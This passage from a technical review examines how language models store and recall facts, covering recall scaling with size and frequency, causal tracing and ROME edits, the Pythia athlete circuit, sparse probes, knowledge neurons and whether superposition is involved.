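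The formula explains 60 per cent of the variance across 384 pairs of model and topic. Size alone explains 42 per cent, and topic adds another 18. Much of the rest comes from differences between models that neither variable captures. For example, the formula predicts an average quality of about 0.17 for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, but Llama averaged 0.32 and Qwen3 0.05. Within a single model family, size explains 74 to 94 per cent of the variance in average quality, but each of these fits uses only three to six models.

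Another problem is that S, which is meant to stand for how often the training text covers a topic, also counts how many papers there are to name. A model asked about energy can name the ten most famous papers out of millions, but there are few papers on rural school dropout and probably none are famous. Scores could therefore fall on narrow topics even if frequency had no effect on the recall of any particular paper. The athlete prompts from the previous section avoid this problem because they fix the fact to be recalled.

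The references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model thus recalled less prominent papers, as expected if recall depends on how often a paper is mentioned in the training data.

### Recall over the course of training

Some developers publish their training text, which lets researchers count documents in it. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each of 1,197 facts in 12 languages, they counted the training documents that contain both the subject and the answer. They then tested checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training.

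In English, accuracy reached about 80 per cent after 209 billion tokens and hardly rose after that, although training continued to 1.7 trillion. Across all languages, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and its probability of recall was weak at 41 billion tokens but 0.95 at 125 billion, and it was 0.93 at 1.7 trillion.

Frequency is much less useful for predicting whether the model recalls any single English fact. The best simple rule predicts a correct answer when at least 108 documents contain the pair. It is right for 82 per cent of the facts, while predicting a correct answer every time would be right for about 80 per cent. Only 7 correct answers fall below the threshold, so nearly all of the rule's mistakes, a little over 200, are facts the model gets wrong despite 108 documents or more. Some of these may reflect ambiguous questions, or documents that mention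 both names without stating the fact. Too little exposure is not a very convincing explanation for the others, because the model saw about seven times as much text after the plateau began as before it and still didn't learn them.

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, followed 160 facts through the training of the same model. Accuracy first reached 80 per cent at 104 billion tokens for a group of facts mostly about places, and at 293 billion for facts whose answer is a person's name, such as the author of a book. The first token of the right name was often among the model's ten most likely tokens before it ranked first. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names are harder because the training text contains more prominent people than prominent places. That explanation relies on competition between possible answers, which can happen whether or not the model stores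 facts in superposition.

### Facts stored but not stated

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate missing facts from inaccessible ones, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model can complete the passage in which it originally appeared, cut off just before the answer, or can correctly answer a question placed after that passage. They count it as known only if the model answers four separate questions about it, two of which give the answer and ask for the subject. For each question, more than half of the gradable answers must be correct.

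The version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts, while the version with 27 billion failed to encode 23 per cent. As the models grew, a larger share of their errors came from facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall. Such facts were the main source of errors in the largest commercial models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Most wrong answers that small models give on this test seem to reflect missing facts, so their answers are a better guide to what they store than large models' answers are. The test can still miss facts that a model has stored. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that on about 7 per cent of questions, a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

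Frequency affects access as well as storage. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from popular pages and 94.5 per cent of those from obscure ones. Without reasoning first, it could recall 85 per cent of the encoded popular facts but only 63 per cent of the encoded obscure ones. Its accuracy would therefore vary with frequency mostly because of differences in access. The gap in encoding was much larger in Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters.

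The wording around a question can also stop a model from giving a fact it has learned. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), six models answered questions with no facts supplied. An instruction to use only supplied facts cut their score from 0.299 to 0.035, because they followed the instruction. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model on new facts. It scored 0.78 on rephrased questions in the plain question-and-answer layout used in training, but 0.30 on the same questions in its chat format.

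Solved examples can also interfere with recall, which matters for one-shot prompts. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) reports that models given worked numerical examples tend to follow the pattern in the numbers instead of using formulas they have stored. This is less of a worry for the athlete prompt, since a model can't infer Michael Jordan's sport from the example of Tiger Woods and golf.

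Models often recall more facts when they reason before answering. Calderon and colleagues found that models built for reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of questions was still 26.2 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent without reasoning, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. Most of the rest seems to come from recalling related facts, which help the model reach the answer. The least capable of the three models they tested gained most, but even that one had 32 billion parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters may not gain as much, because it has far fewer stored facts to recover.

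*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that different parameters support the same fact in different tasks. If so, a model may store one fact more than once, and the number of facts it can recall may differ from the number of items it has stored.

### From the curve to superposition

Smith and colleagues explain their formula using superposition. In their account, each fact has its own direction in a space of N dimensions. Reading one fact returns its signal plus interference from the others. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.02 for 2,500 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. The model recalls a fact if the fact's signal, which grows with frequency, is stronger than the interference. Larger models have more dimensions and therefore less interference, so they can recall rarer facts.

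To derive the formula from this picture, the team assumes three power laws: signal strength grows as a power of frequency, N as a power of P, and frequency as a power of S. The logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio is then a weighted sum of log P and log S. But the data determine only combinations of the three exponents, so the account could fit almost any pair of positive coefficients. The team chose the logistic function because it is convenient and stays between 0 and 1. They describe the data as consistent with their account and don't claim that the data rule out other explanations.

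As evidence that real models work in this regime, they cite *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025). Liu's team used toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with up to 10,240 features, and adjusted the amount of superposition during training. When superposition was strong, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, across a wide range of feature frequencies. The team then examined four families of language models, including Pythia. The average squared overlap between the models' vectors also fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/m^0.91.

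The vectors were the rows of the language-model head, the final matrix that gives each token in the vocabulary its score. Pythia 2.8B has about 50,000 rows, one per token, in 2,560 dimensions. Because there are more rows than dimensions, they can't all be perpendicular. Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, which is 0.00039 here, and no arrangement of 50,000 unit vectors can get below about 0.00037. A result near 1/m therefore shows that the rows don't bunch together much, but not whether their arrangement is learned or random.

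It also doesn't show that the model has more features than dimensions. Tokens share properties, such as being plural or naming a sport, so the 50,000 rows could be different mixtures of 2,560 or fewer features. Olah calls this composition and contrasts it with superposition.

The loss is better evidence of superposition. Token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent near 1, for which the toy model without superposition predicts almost no improvement with width, but real models improve much faster. However, attention and MLP layers also contribute to the loss, and Liu, Liu and Gore say they don't know how their contribution changes with depth. They also mention an older model that predicts a loss proportional to 1/m without superposition, because many parameters do the same job with independent errors. They consider it relevant mainly to networks with excess capacity.

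Even if token vectors are in superposition, that is little evidence of how the model stores facts. The row for " basketball" is the same for every basketball player, so it can't show whether Michael Jordan has his own direction at the last token of his name, or whether the neurons that look up his sport are also used for other people. Both questions are about the middle of the network, which the study didn't measure.

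Other explanations, such as limited exposure, fit the recall curve just as well. Suppose that each mention of a fact gives a model a 1 per cent chance of learning it permanently. The model will recall 10 per cent of the facts mentioned 10 times, 63 per cent of those mentioned 100 times, and nearly all of those mentioned 1,000 times. If a larger model has a 5 per cent chance per mention, it will recall 40 per cent of the facts mentioned 10 times. In this example, recall rises with both size and frequency even though no fact interferes with another.

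Limited parameters are another possible explanation. A model could store the most common facts in separate places and drop the rest when it runs out of room. A larger model would then also store some of the less common facts. The weak-superposition networks of Liu, Liu and Gore behave much like this, and their loss also follows a power law when feature frequencies do. Smith and colleagues found that total parameters predict recall fairly well even in models that use only some of their parameters for each token. They take this as support for superposition, but separate storage would also produce this result.

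Apparent effects of size may also come from training data, which often differs in newer and larger models. A frequency effect can arise mostly from access, as it does in Gemini 3 Pro.

Smith and colleagues found that accuracy declines gradually as models get smaller, and that many references describe a real paper with some details wrong. Noise from interference would produce these partly wrong references, but so would a model that stores each fact either cleanly or not at all, because a reference contains several facts. For example, a model that has stored a paper's title and authors separately, but has never stored its year, will give the right title and authors with the wrong date.

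## Tracing a fact through a pretrained model

Recall scores don't show which parts of a model produce the answer, so researchers use ablation and patching to find out. Most of these experiments suggest that the model retrieves information about an entity at the last token of its name, and that attention heads later move the requested attribute to the end of the prompt. The experiments also suggest which layers retrieve the information, so the search for superposition can focus on those layers.

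### Causal tracing

Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's embeddings and then restores one activation at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to trace 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring late layers at the end of the prompt also helped a lot, which is unsurprising because the answer has to be there by then.

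Restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

A restored vector could help because it already contains the answer, or because it contains a clean copy of the name for later layers to look up. To separate these cases, the team restored a vector but kept the MLP outputs at that position fixed at their values from the noisy run. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. The low layers seem to carry the name, which the middle MLP layers turn into something closer to the answer. Fixing the attention outputs in the same way did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers.

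Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers store facts. In their account, each of these layers takes in a representation of the subject and adds properties it has stored to the residual stream, and attention copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a fact equally well.

They tested this by rewriting facts in the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the output matrix W of one MLP layer as an associative memory. The activations of the layer's neurons at the end of the name form a key k, and the layer returns the value Wk. To move Seattle's Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" and changes the matrix to

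Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here k* is the Space Needle's key, and C describes how keys vary and overlap in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. The edit also slightly changes the value for any other key that overlaps with k*. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and the keys have length 1, a landmark whose key overlaps with k* by 0.1 receives a tenth of the change made to the Space Needle's value. This is interference between stored facts, which the factor C⁻¹ is meant to keep small.

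After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer 99.8 per cent of the time on a standard editing test with 10,000 records, up from 22.2 per cent. This seemed to confirm that the tracing had found where the model stores its facts.

### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best at the layers where tracing shows the largest effect. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with how much a ROME edit raised the probability of a chosen false answer.

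The tracing effect was almost unrelated to edit success. The correlation between them was near zero in most layers and −0.13 in layer 6, which ROME edits by default in this model. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Part of the reason may be that ROME rarely fails. Its average score was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase's team also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these cases, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. That left much more to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

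Editing a layer that didn't originally store a fact can still change the model's answer, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose that six MLP layers each add 1 point to the score of "Seattle". If an edit makes a seventh layer add 10 points to "Paris", the answer changes even though all six original contributions are still there. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that training put it there. ROME's success also doesn't show how many neurons the model originally used for the Space Needle.

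Hase and colleagues still think tracing helps show where the model carries a fact while it runs. But the method is imprecise, because experimenters often restore five or ten neighbouring layers together, and averages hide large differences between facts. In GPT-J, editing methods usually target layers 4 to 9, but for many facts the largest effect was in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

### Enrichment, relation and extraction

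Tracing finds important vectors but reveals little about what they contain. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines their contents and how information moves between them. It uses GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with facts from CounterFact, and describes recall as a three-step process.

The first is enrichment of the subject. The team passed the stream at the subject's last token through the model's final matrix, as if the model had to predict a word there, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Joe Montana, an American football player, GPT-J's tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The team counted how many of the 50 appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share came close to 50 per cent in the upper layers of GPT-2 XL but was 4.1 per cent for the average of the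 token embeddings in the subject's name, so most of these associations come from later processing.

Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers cut the share by about 88 per cent, while doing the same to attention layers cut it by less than 30 per cent. The MLP layers thus provide most of the enrichment. However, a word that appears near Montana's name in Wikipedia isn't necessarily a fact about him.

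In the second step, information about the relation reaches the last position in the prompt. Blocking attention from that position to the tokens outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 per cent. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60 per cent, but in later layers, so the last position seems to receive information about the relation before it receives the answer.

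In the third step, attention extracts the attribute. For 68.2 per cent of the prompts, the model's answer was the top-scoring token in the vector that at least one attention layer wrote to the last position. The figure for MLP layers was 31.3 per cent. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens readable from the subject's vector, so the attention heads do more than copy that vector's most prominent content.

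Some facts seem to be stored in the attention heads' weights as well. In 30.2 per cent of the extraction cases in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights link a token of the subject directly to the answer. About 150 heads did this, and the most frequently used ones hold hundreds of such links. This makes it harder to compare the number of facts with the number of neurons, because neurons don't do all of the storage.

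The estimates are approximate because the final matrix isn't designed to decode intermediate layers and does so poorly for early ones. Saynova and colleagues' work also suggests that the CounterFact averages mix recall with guesswork.

### The athlete circuit

Google DeepMind's team studied the much narrower three-sports task, so it could be more specific about which components do what. The team worked backwards from the answer in Pythia 2.8B.

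The team first used path patching, which changes an activation but lets the change reach only one chosen destination. In a prompt about Tim Duncan, who played basketball, the team could replace one head's output with that head's output from a prompt about George Brett, who played baseball, and pass the change only to the model's final matrix. A large effect on the logit difference means that the head contributes the sport directly to the answer.

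Only a few components had much effect. The six most important heads mostly attended from the end of the prompt to the last token of the athlete's name, or to "resting" tokens such as the line break, where heads often attend when they are inactive. Since the output of these six heads needs no further processing, the stream at the name must already contain the sport in a form that a head can read.

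The most important head is L16H20, which is head 20 in layer 16, counting both from 0. At the end of the prompt, it reads the vector at the name position and writes the sport into the answer. At the name position, it reads the same vector and writes a result there, which the next five most important heads then read. Its input comes mainly from MLP outputs at the name position.

An attention head is linear once its attention weights are fixed. The team could therefore turn L16H20 into a probe without training one:

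score(s) = u_s · W_OV(h − h̄)

h is the stream at the last token of the name, h̄ is its average, W_OV is the map that the head applies to whatever it reads, and u_s is the row of the final matrix for sport s. The sport with the highest score is the prediction. This probe replaced everything from layer 16 onwards at the name position, and accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 per cent. The 100 per cent reflects how the team selected the athletes, but the small drop is informative, since this probe, unlike a trained one, uses a map that the model itself applies.

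The team then moved the probe to earlier layers to see when the sport becomes readable. Accuracy was about 90 per cent by layer 6 and levelled off around layer 8. MLP layers 8, 11 and 13 also have a large effect on L16H20, and the team guesses that these layers strengthen a signal that is already there.

Two further simplifications narrowed the search. The first removed the context before the name, which the lookup hardly needs. The second replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages, and accuracy again fell only slightly. But accuracy collapsed when attention was ablated in layer 0 or layer 1. The first two layers apparently bring the parts of the name together, and the following MLP layers can then process them without further help from attention.

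| Version of the circuit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 100% |
| Probe from L16H20 replaces layers 16 and up | 98% |
| Same probe, reading after layer 6 | About 90% |
| Context and later attention removed, reading after layer 6 | 85% |
| Context and later attention removed, reading after layer 15 | 94% |
| MLP 1 also removed, reading after layer 6 | 81% |
| MLP 1 also removed, reading after layer 15 | 90% |

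The team chose layer 6 as the end of the lookup partly for convenience. They say they could have stopped almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15, since accuracy rises fairly smoothly, with smaller gains after about layer 5.

Removing MLP 1 simplifies the start of the circuit. In Pythia, attention and MLP layers work in parallel, so MLP 0's only input is the embedding of the current token. Its output is the same wherever the token appears, so a second table of embeddings could replace it. Without MLP 1, the first two layers only embed tokens and move the results between positions.

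For names of exactly two tokens, the team also fixed the attention weights at their averages, with little further loss. The input to layer 2 then becomes a sum:

h = E_first(first name) + E_last(surname) + c

E_last gives the surname's embedding plus MLP 0's output for it. E_first gives what the first two attention layers copy from the first name, and c is a constant from the start marker. The tables are separate because "Duncan" must have a different vector as a first name than as a surname.

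As in the earlier example of Michael Jordan and David Smith, a linear probe on such a sum can't recognise combinations of names. For athletes whose separate names don't reveal their sport, the non-linear step must therefore come later. Since attention has been ruled out, that step must happen in the MLP layers from 2 onwards, and most of this computation happens in layers 2 to 6.

### Several heads, one answer

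The athlete study measured how the model chooses between sports. Chughtai and colleagues also studied how Pythia 2.8B arrives at a sport. They split each head's contribution to the logits by the position it comes from. They call a head a subject head if the subject contributes more than ten times as much as the relation, and a relation head if the reverse holds. Mixed heads draw on both, and MLP layers at the end of the prompt provide a fourth contribution.

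Subject heads are less selective than the account of Geva and colleagues might suggest. One of them raises the score of "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The model can still answer correctly because the contributions from the subject and the relation add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the subject adds 3 points each to "basketball", "NBA" and "Lakers", and the relation adds 3 each to "basketball", "tennis", "golf" and "football". If these are the only six tokens, the probability of "basketball" is 32 per cent with the subject alone and 24 per cent with the relation alone. With both, it is 80 per cent, because "basketball" is the only token that gets 6 points.

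Chughtai and colleagues found that head L22H17 extracts basketball but no other sport. Google DeepMind's team independently found that L22H17 matters consistently for basketball players, and otherwise only for some baseball players. Different heads may therefore read different sports from the same vector, so L16H20's probe summarizes the readout very well but does not fully describe it.

Linear readout also works better for some relations than for others. *Factual Association*, a set of course notes by Kowshik and Feucht (2024), summarises work by Hernandez and colleagues that approximates the model's route from subject to answer with one linear map plus a constant for each relation. This approximation matches the model's answers well for some relations but much less well for others, such as company to chief executive. Sports may be an easy case because there are only three answers to tell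 apart.

### Are early layers only for nearby tokens?

The athlete results suggested a more general idea, which Google DeepMind's team calls the multi-token embedding hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the early layers build something like an embedding for the whole name at its last token, regardless of what the surrounding text is about, and later layers can read attributes from it linearly. For instance, adding "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" made little difference to the residual stream.

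Google DeepMind's team also tested a stronger claim, that early layers process only nearby tokens in any kind of text. It ran the model on passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text, and again on only the last few tokens of each passage. It then subtracted the average stream and measured the cosine similarity between the two streams at the final token. If the claim is true, the similarity in early layers should be close to 1.

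It was much higher in early layers than in later ones, falling gradually over roughly the first ten layers, but even with ten tokens of context it normally stayed below 1. The team calls this a soft specialisation.

The team also cut the text down to the current token alone, to test the simpler explanation that this token dominates the stream early on, whatever the context. The similarity was then far lower than with five tokens, even after layer 0, so the early layers do use the neighbouring tokens.

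Word fragments depended least on distant text, as the hypothesis predicts, since they often have no meaning without the text next to them. Punctuation depended on distant text most, possibly because commas, for example, hold summaries of the preceding clause. So the strong claim is false for text in general, but the weaker claim about names doesn't depend on it.

### Other models and other routes

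Later experiments mostly support an early site at the name and a late site at the end of the prompt. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports that even in a two-layer toy model, the first MLP layer scores higher than the second in causal tracing. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) finds both sites in every language model it tests, though the models it names are larger, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. When some of these models receive a picture of the entity instead of its name, only the late site is active.

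*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examines a one-shot sport prompt with a solved example about Jordan and a question about Tom Brady. Here too, later heads move "football" to the last token, and two MLP layers strengthen it. Because this is only one prompt, it is more an illustration of the circuit than a replication.

The roles of attention and MLP layers in recall are less settled. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran three kinds of test on 17 models with 0.1 to 14 billion parameters, using 100 correctly recalled facts for each model. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last token of the subject had a large effect, as Meng's team had found. In the Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, especially in the 1.5-billion-parameter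 version.

Their second test, which started from a restored state and put one component's damaged output back, gave a different result. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, damaging the most important MLP layer removed 84 per cent of the recovery, while damaging the most important attention layer removed only 8 per cent. The team suspects that information can bypass a single damaged attention layer, so it ran a third test that set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. Blocking early attention in Qwen this way greatly reduced the number of subject-related tokens the model produced, and the team concludes that Qwen stores many of its facts in attention layers.

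The tests better support a weaker conclusion. Early attention has to bring the parts of a name together before any MLP layer can look the name up. Blocking it will therefore destroy recall, as happened with layers 0 and 1 in Pythia, even if the attention layers store no facts. Restoring it could help for the same reason, by supplying a clean copy of the earlier name tokens. Choe and colleagues do show that the pattern in GPT-2 XL isn't universal. Even models of the same family can differ, and Llama 3.2 3B showed no clear attention effect in the first test but a strong one in the third.

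Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) pose a more serious challenge in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They gave GPT-2 small (117 million parameters, 12 layers) prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". Two late attention heads moved the country's name to the end of the prompt, where it was readable from the residual stream at layer 9 before the capital overtook it at layer 10. A late MLP layer pushed the stream from the country towards the capital. In this account, the lookup happens at the end of the prompt, after the model has seen the question.

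Lv and colleagues used only 15 countries and one relation in their main experiment, but they report similar results for other models, including OPT-1.3B, and for one-shot prompts. The two accounts can both be right. "France" is a single common token, so the model doesn't need to assemble a name, and one of the two heads could produce some capitals from the plain embedding of a country. Athletes' names are much rarer and usually need several tokens. A model may well use an early lookup for most people and a late one for some countries. The athlete circuit thus describes one kind of recall well, but separate tests are needed to show whether it applies to birthplaces or book authors.

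### A place to look for superposition

For the athletes, the interventions reduce a 32-layer model to a fairly small problem. For two-token names, a sum of two vectors goes into MLP layers 2 to 6, and a linear map reads the sport from the output of those layers. Superposition would be useful for the hard part, recognising combinations of names, but none of these experiments shows that the model uses it.

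The five layers have 51,200 neurons, or about 34 for each of the 1,500 athletes. One network could give every athlete 34 private neurons, while in another every neuron could respond to hundreds of athletes, so that only the neurons' combined responses identify a person. Both could have the same probe accuracy after each layer, and both would fail if an experimenter ablated all five layers. Patching a whole stream vector would carry the sport from one athlete to another in either network. These methods treat a layer's output as one object, so they can't show how information about the athletes is distributed across its neurons.

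The linear readout doesn't show whether the model uses superposition either. Three sports need at most three directions, and the stream has 2,560 dimensions. Thousands of basketball players can share one "basketball" direction without any superposition in the output. The stream would hold more features than dimensions only if it also represented a great many other attributes, or a separate feature for each person, and nobody counted either in these experiments.

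The gradual rise in accuracy could occur because layer 3 recognises some athletes and layer 5 others, or because the model spreads each athlete over several layers, with every layer adding a little evidence. Accuracy averaged over athletes can't distinguish these cases, so an experimenter has to follow individual athletes and neurons through the five layers.

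## Tests on individual neurons

Researchers have also studied neurons one at a time or in small groups to find out how a layer's computation is divided among them. Some neurons have recognisable roles, including one in Pythia 2.8B that responds to baseball players. But most of the athlete lookup involves many neurons at once, and the team that studied it couldn't work out how those neurons produce the answer.

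### Sparse probes and word pairs

An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so a good score doesn't show how many of them carry the feature. Gurnee and colleagues therefore used k-sparse probes, linear classifiers with at most k non-zero weights. If a probe does well with k = 1, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature, but if it needs five neurons, the feature is probably distributed.

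Choosing the neurons is difficult because a layer of 10,240 neurons contains 52 million pairs and far more groups of three or four. The team first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the feature. For small k, they then used an exact optimisation method to find the best group among these. For larger k, they trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and repeated this until k neurons were left. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

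The main evidence for superposition comes from 21 word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each pair, the team collected 2,000 short texts that ended with the pair, 4,000 that ended with the first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended with a different word followed by the second. A neuron that responds only to "security" could not separate the texts ending in "social security" from the rest, but many single neurons separated their pair from the other texts almost perfectly.

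On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Its strongest activations alone would be misleading, because 16 of the top 20 in a sample of 10 billion tokens came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

One such neuron doesn't give later layers enough information to identify the phrase, but several together can. The team found three neurons in the same layer that all respond to "social security". Each also responds to other phrases, some more strongly, but these differ from neuron to neuron. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each neuron has an activation of 2 for "social security" and 3 for some phrase that doesn't activate the other two. The three activations add up to 6 for "social security" and only 3 for any of the other phrases. In the real model, the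 sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the team observed.

The three neurons are polysemantic, and the representation of "social security" is distributed. Superposition also requires more features than neurons. The team argued that this was the case but didn't count the features. The argument is fairly convincing for the smallest model, which has 2,048 neurons per layer. English has far more common phrases than that, so a layer that detects most of them has to share neurons between them. But the experiment covered only 21 pairs, and nobody knows how many phrases the layer detects.

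The team also checked whether a simple rotation could explain the results. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, single neurons would detect word pairs no better than random combinations of neurons. The 50 best neurons did better than the 50 best random combinations, so the features don't seem to point in arbitrary directions.

Neurons in the early layers also tend to have large input weights and large negative biases, as one would expect if they have to suppress many partial matches. This is weaker evidence for superposition, because a neuron that detects only one word pair needs a negative bias too, as in ReLU(x + y − 1).

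The results for facts about people look less like superposition. Probes for athletes found neurons for particular sports. Most of these neurons respond to anything about the sport, including players' names, though the ice hockey neuron seems to respond to Canada. Other neurons respond to a person's gender or to whether the person is alive. A probe for living female footballers might therefore need three neurons because of composition, in which the model combines three separate features. Ablating any one of these neurons had little effect on the model's answers about people. The model may have computed the fact earlier, or other neurons may perform the same function.

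### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made a stronger claim, that a handful of neurons express each fact. They studied BERT-base, an older model with 12 layers and 36,864 neurons that fills in a blank in a sentence, as in "The capital of Ireland is __". They gave each neuron a score for its contribution to the right answer:

score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

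Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, P(w) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is w, and P′ is the slope of P. The integral adds up the changes in probability as the activation rises from zero to w̄, so the score equals P(w̄) − P(0). It estimates how much the probability of the right answer would fall if the experimenter set this one neuron to zero.

For each wording of a fact, the team kept neurons that scored at least 20 per cent as much as the top neuron. It then discarded neurons that met this threshold for too few wordings, since these might respond to the phrasing instead of the fact. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. When the team rewrote the output weights of these neurons to insert a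 false answer, the model gave that answer 34.4 per cent of the time, whereas it never did so after the same change to random neurons.

The number of neurons per fact is small partly because the team adjusted the required share of wordings for each relation until the average fell between two and five neurons. The selection also favours neurons whose removal lowers the probability of the answer, so some drop was almost guaranteed. The team examined neurons only at the blank, and most of those it found were in the last few layers, so they may help to output an answer that earlier layers have already retrieved.

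Dai and colleagues' figures imply that facts share neurons. If the average of 4.13 neurons per fact holds for all 27,738 facts in the dataset, each neuron in BERT is used for about three facts on average. But two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none. A neuron that promotes "Paris", or the names of capitals in general, would produce this pattern without superposition.

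Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar and found equally few neurons. In BERT, the method identified one neuron for most phrases with "this" or "that", and another for all phrases with "these" or "those". Setting the second neuron to zero made "two" and "several" less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, which can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule about plurals.

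Such interventions overturned at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices between the right and wrong form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues on two other models and two datasets, in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the time.

ROME edits succeed far more often but can be just as narrow. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

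Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge. Whether such patterns count as knowledge is partly a question of definition, and it matters little for superposition. The low success rates are more relevant because they suggest that much of what produces an answer lies outside the few neurons that the method selects.

### Why one neuron can't pick out two names

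In Pythia 2.8B, the athlete lookup happens earlier, in MLP layers 2 to 6. For two-token names it starts from a sum of two name vectors, and the example of Michael Jordan and David Smith showed that a threshold on such a sum can't separate players from non-players. The same limit applies to a single neuron in the first of these layers. Let s be its input before the non-linearity, leaving aside the rescaling by γ. For the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan,

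s(Michael Jordan) + s(Tim Duncan) = s(Michael Duncan) + s(Tim Jordan)

If both terms on the left are above the neuron's threshold, at least one on the right must be too. A neuron that fires on both players therefore also fires on Michael Duncan, Tim Jordan or both.

For example, suppose the neuron's threshold is 1, and Michael contributes 1.0, Jordan 0.2, Tim 0.5 and Duncan 0.6. Michael Jordan scores 1.2 and Tim Duncan scores 1.1, so the neuron fires on both players. Tim Jordan scores 0.7, but Michael Duncan scores 1.6, more than either player. Other weights could shift the false positive to Tim Jordan but couldn't remove it.

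A network can get around this by combining neurons whose errors differ, or by breaking up the sum before it looks up the name. Google DeepMind's team tested both hypotheses on the five layers.

### Two hypotheses about the lookup

The single-step detokenisation hypothesis is that many neurons each recognise a set of athletes directly from the name tokens. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would fire when the first name is Michael or Tim and the surname is Jordan or Duncan. It would also fire on Tim Jordan, and it would add the facts about both players whichever one the text mentions. These errors are tolerable if each neuron covers a different set of athletes.

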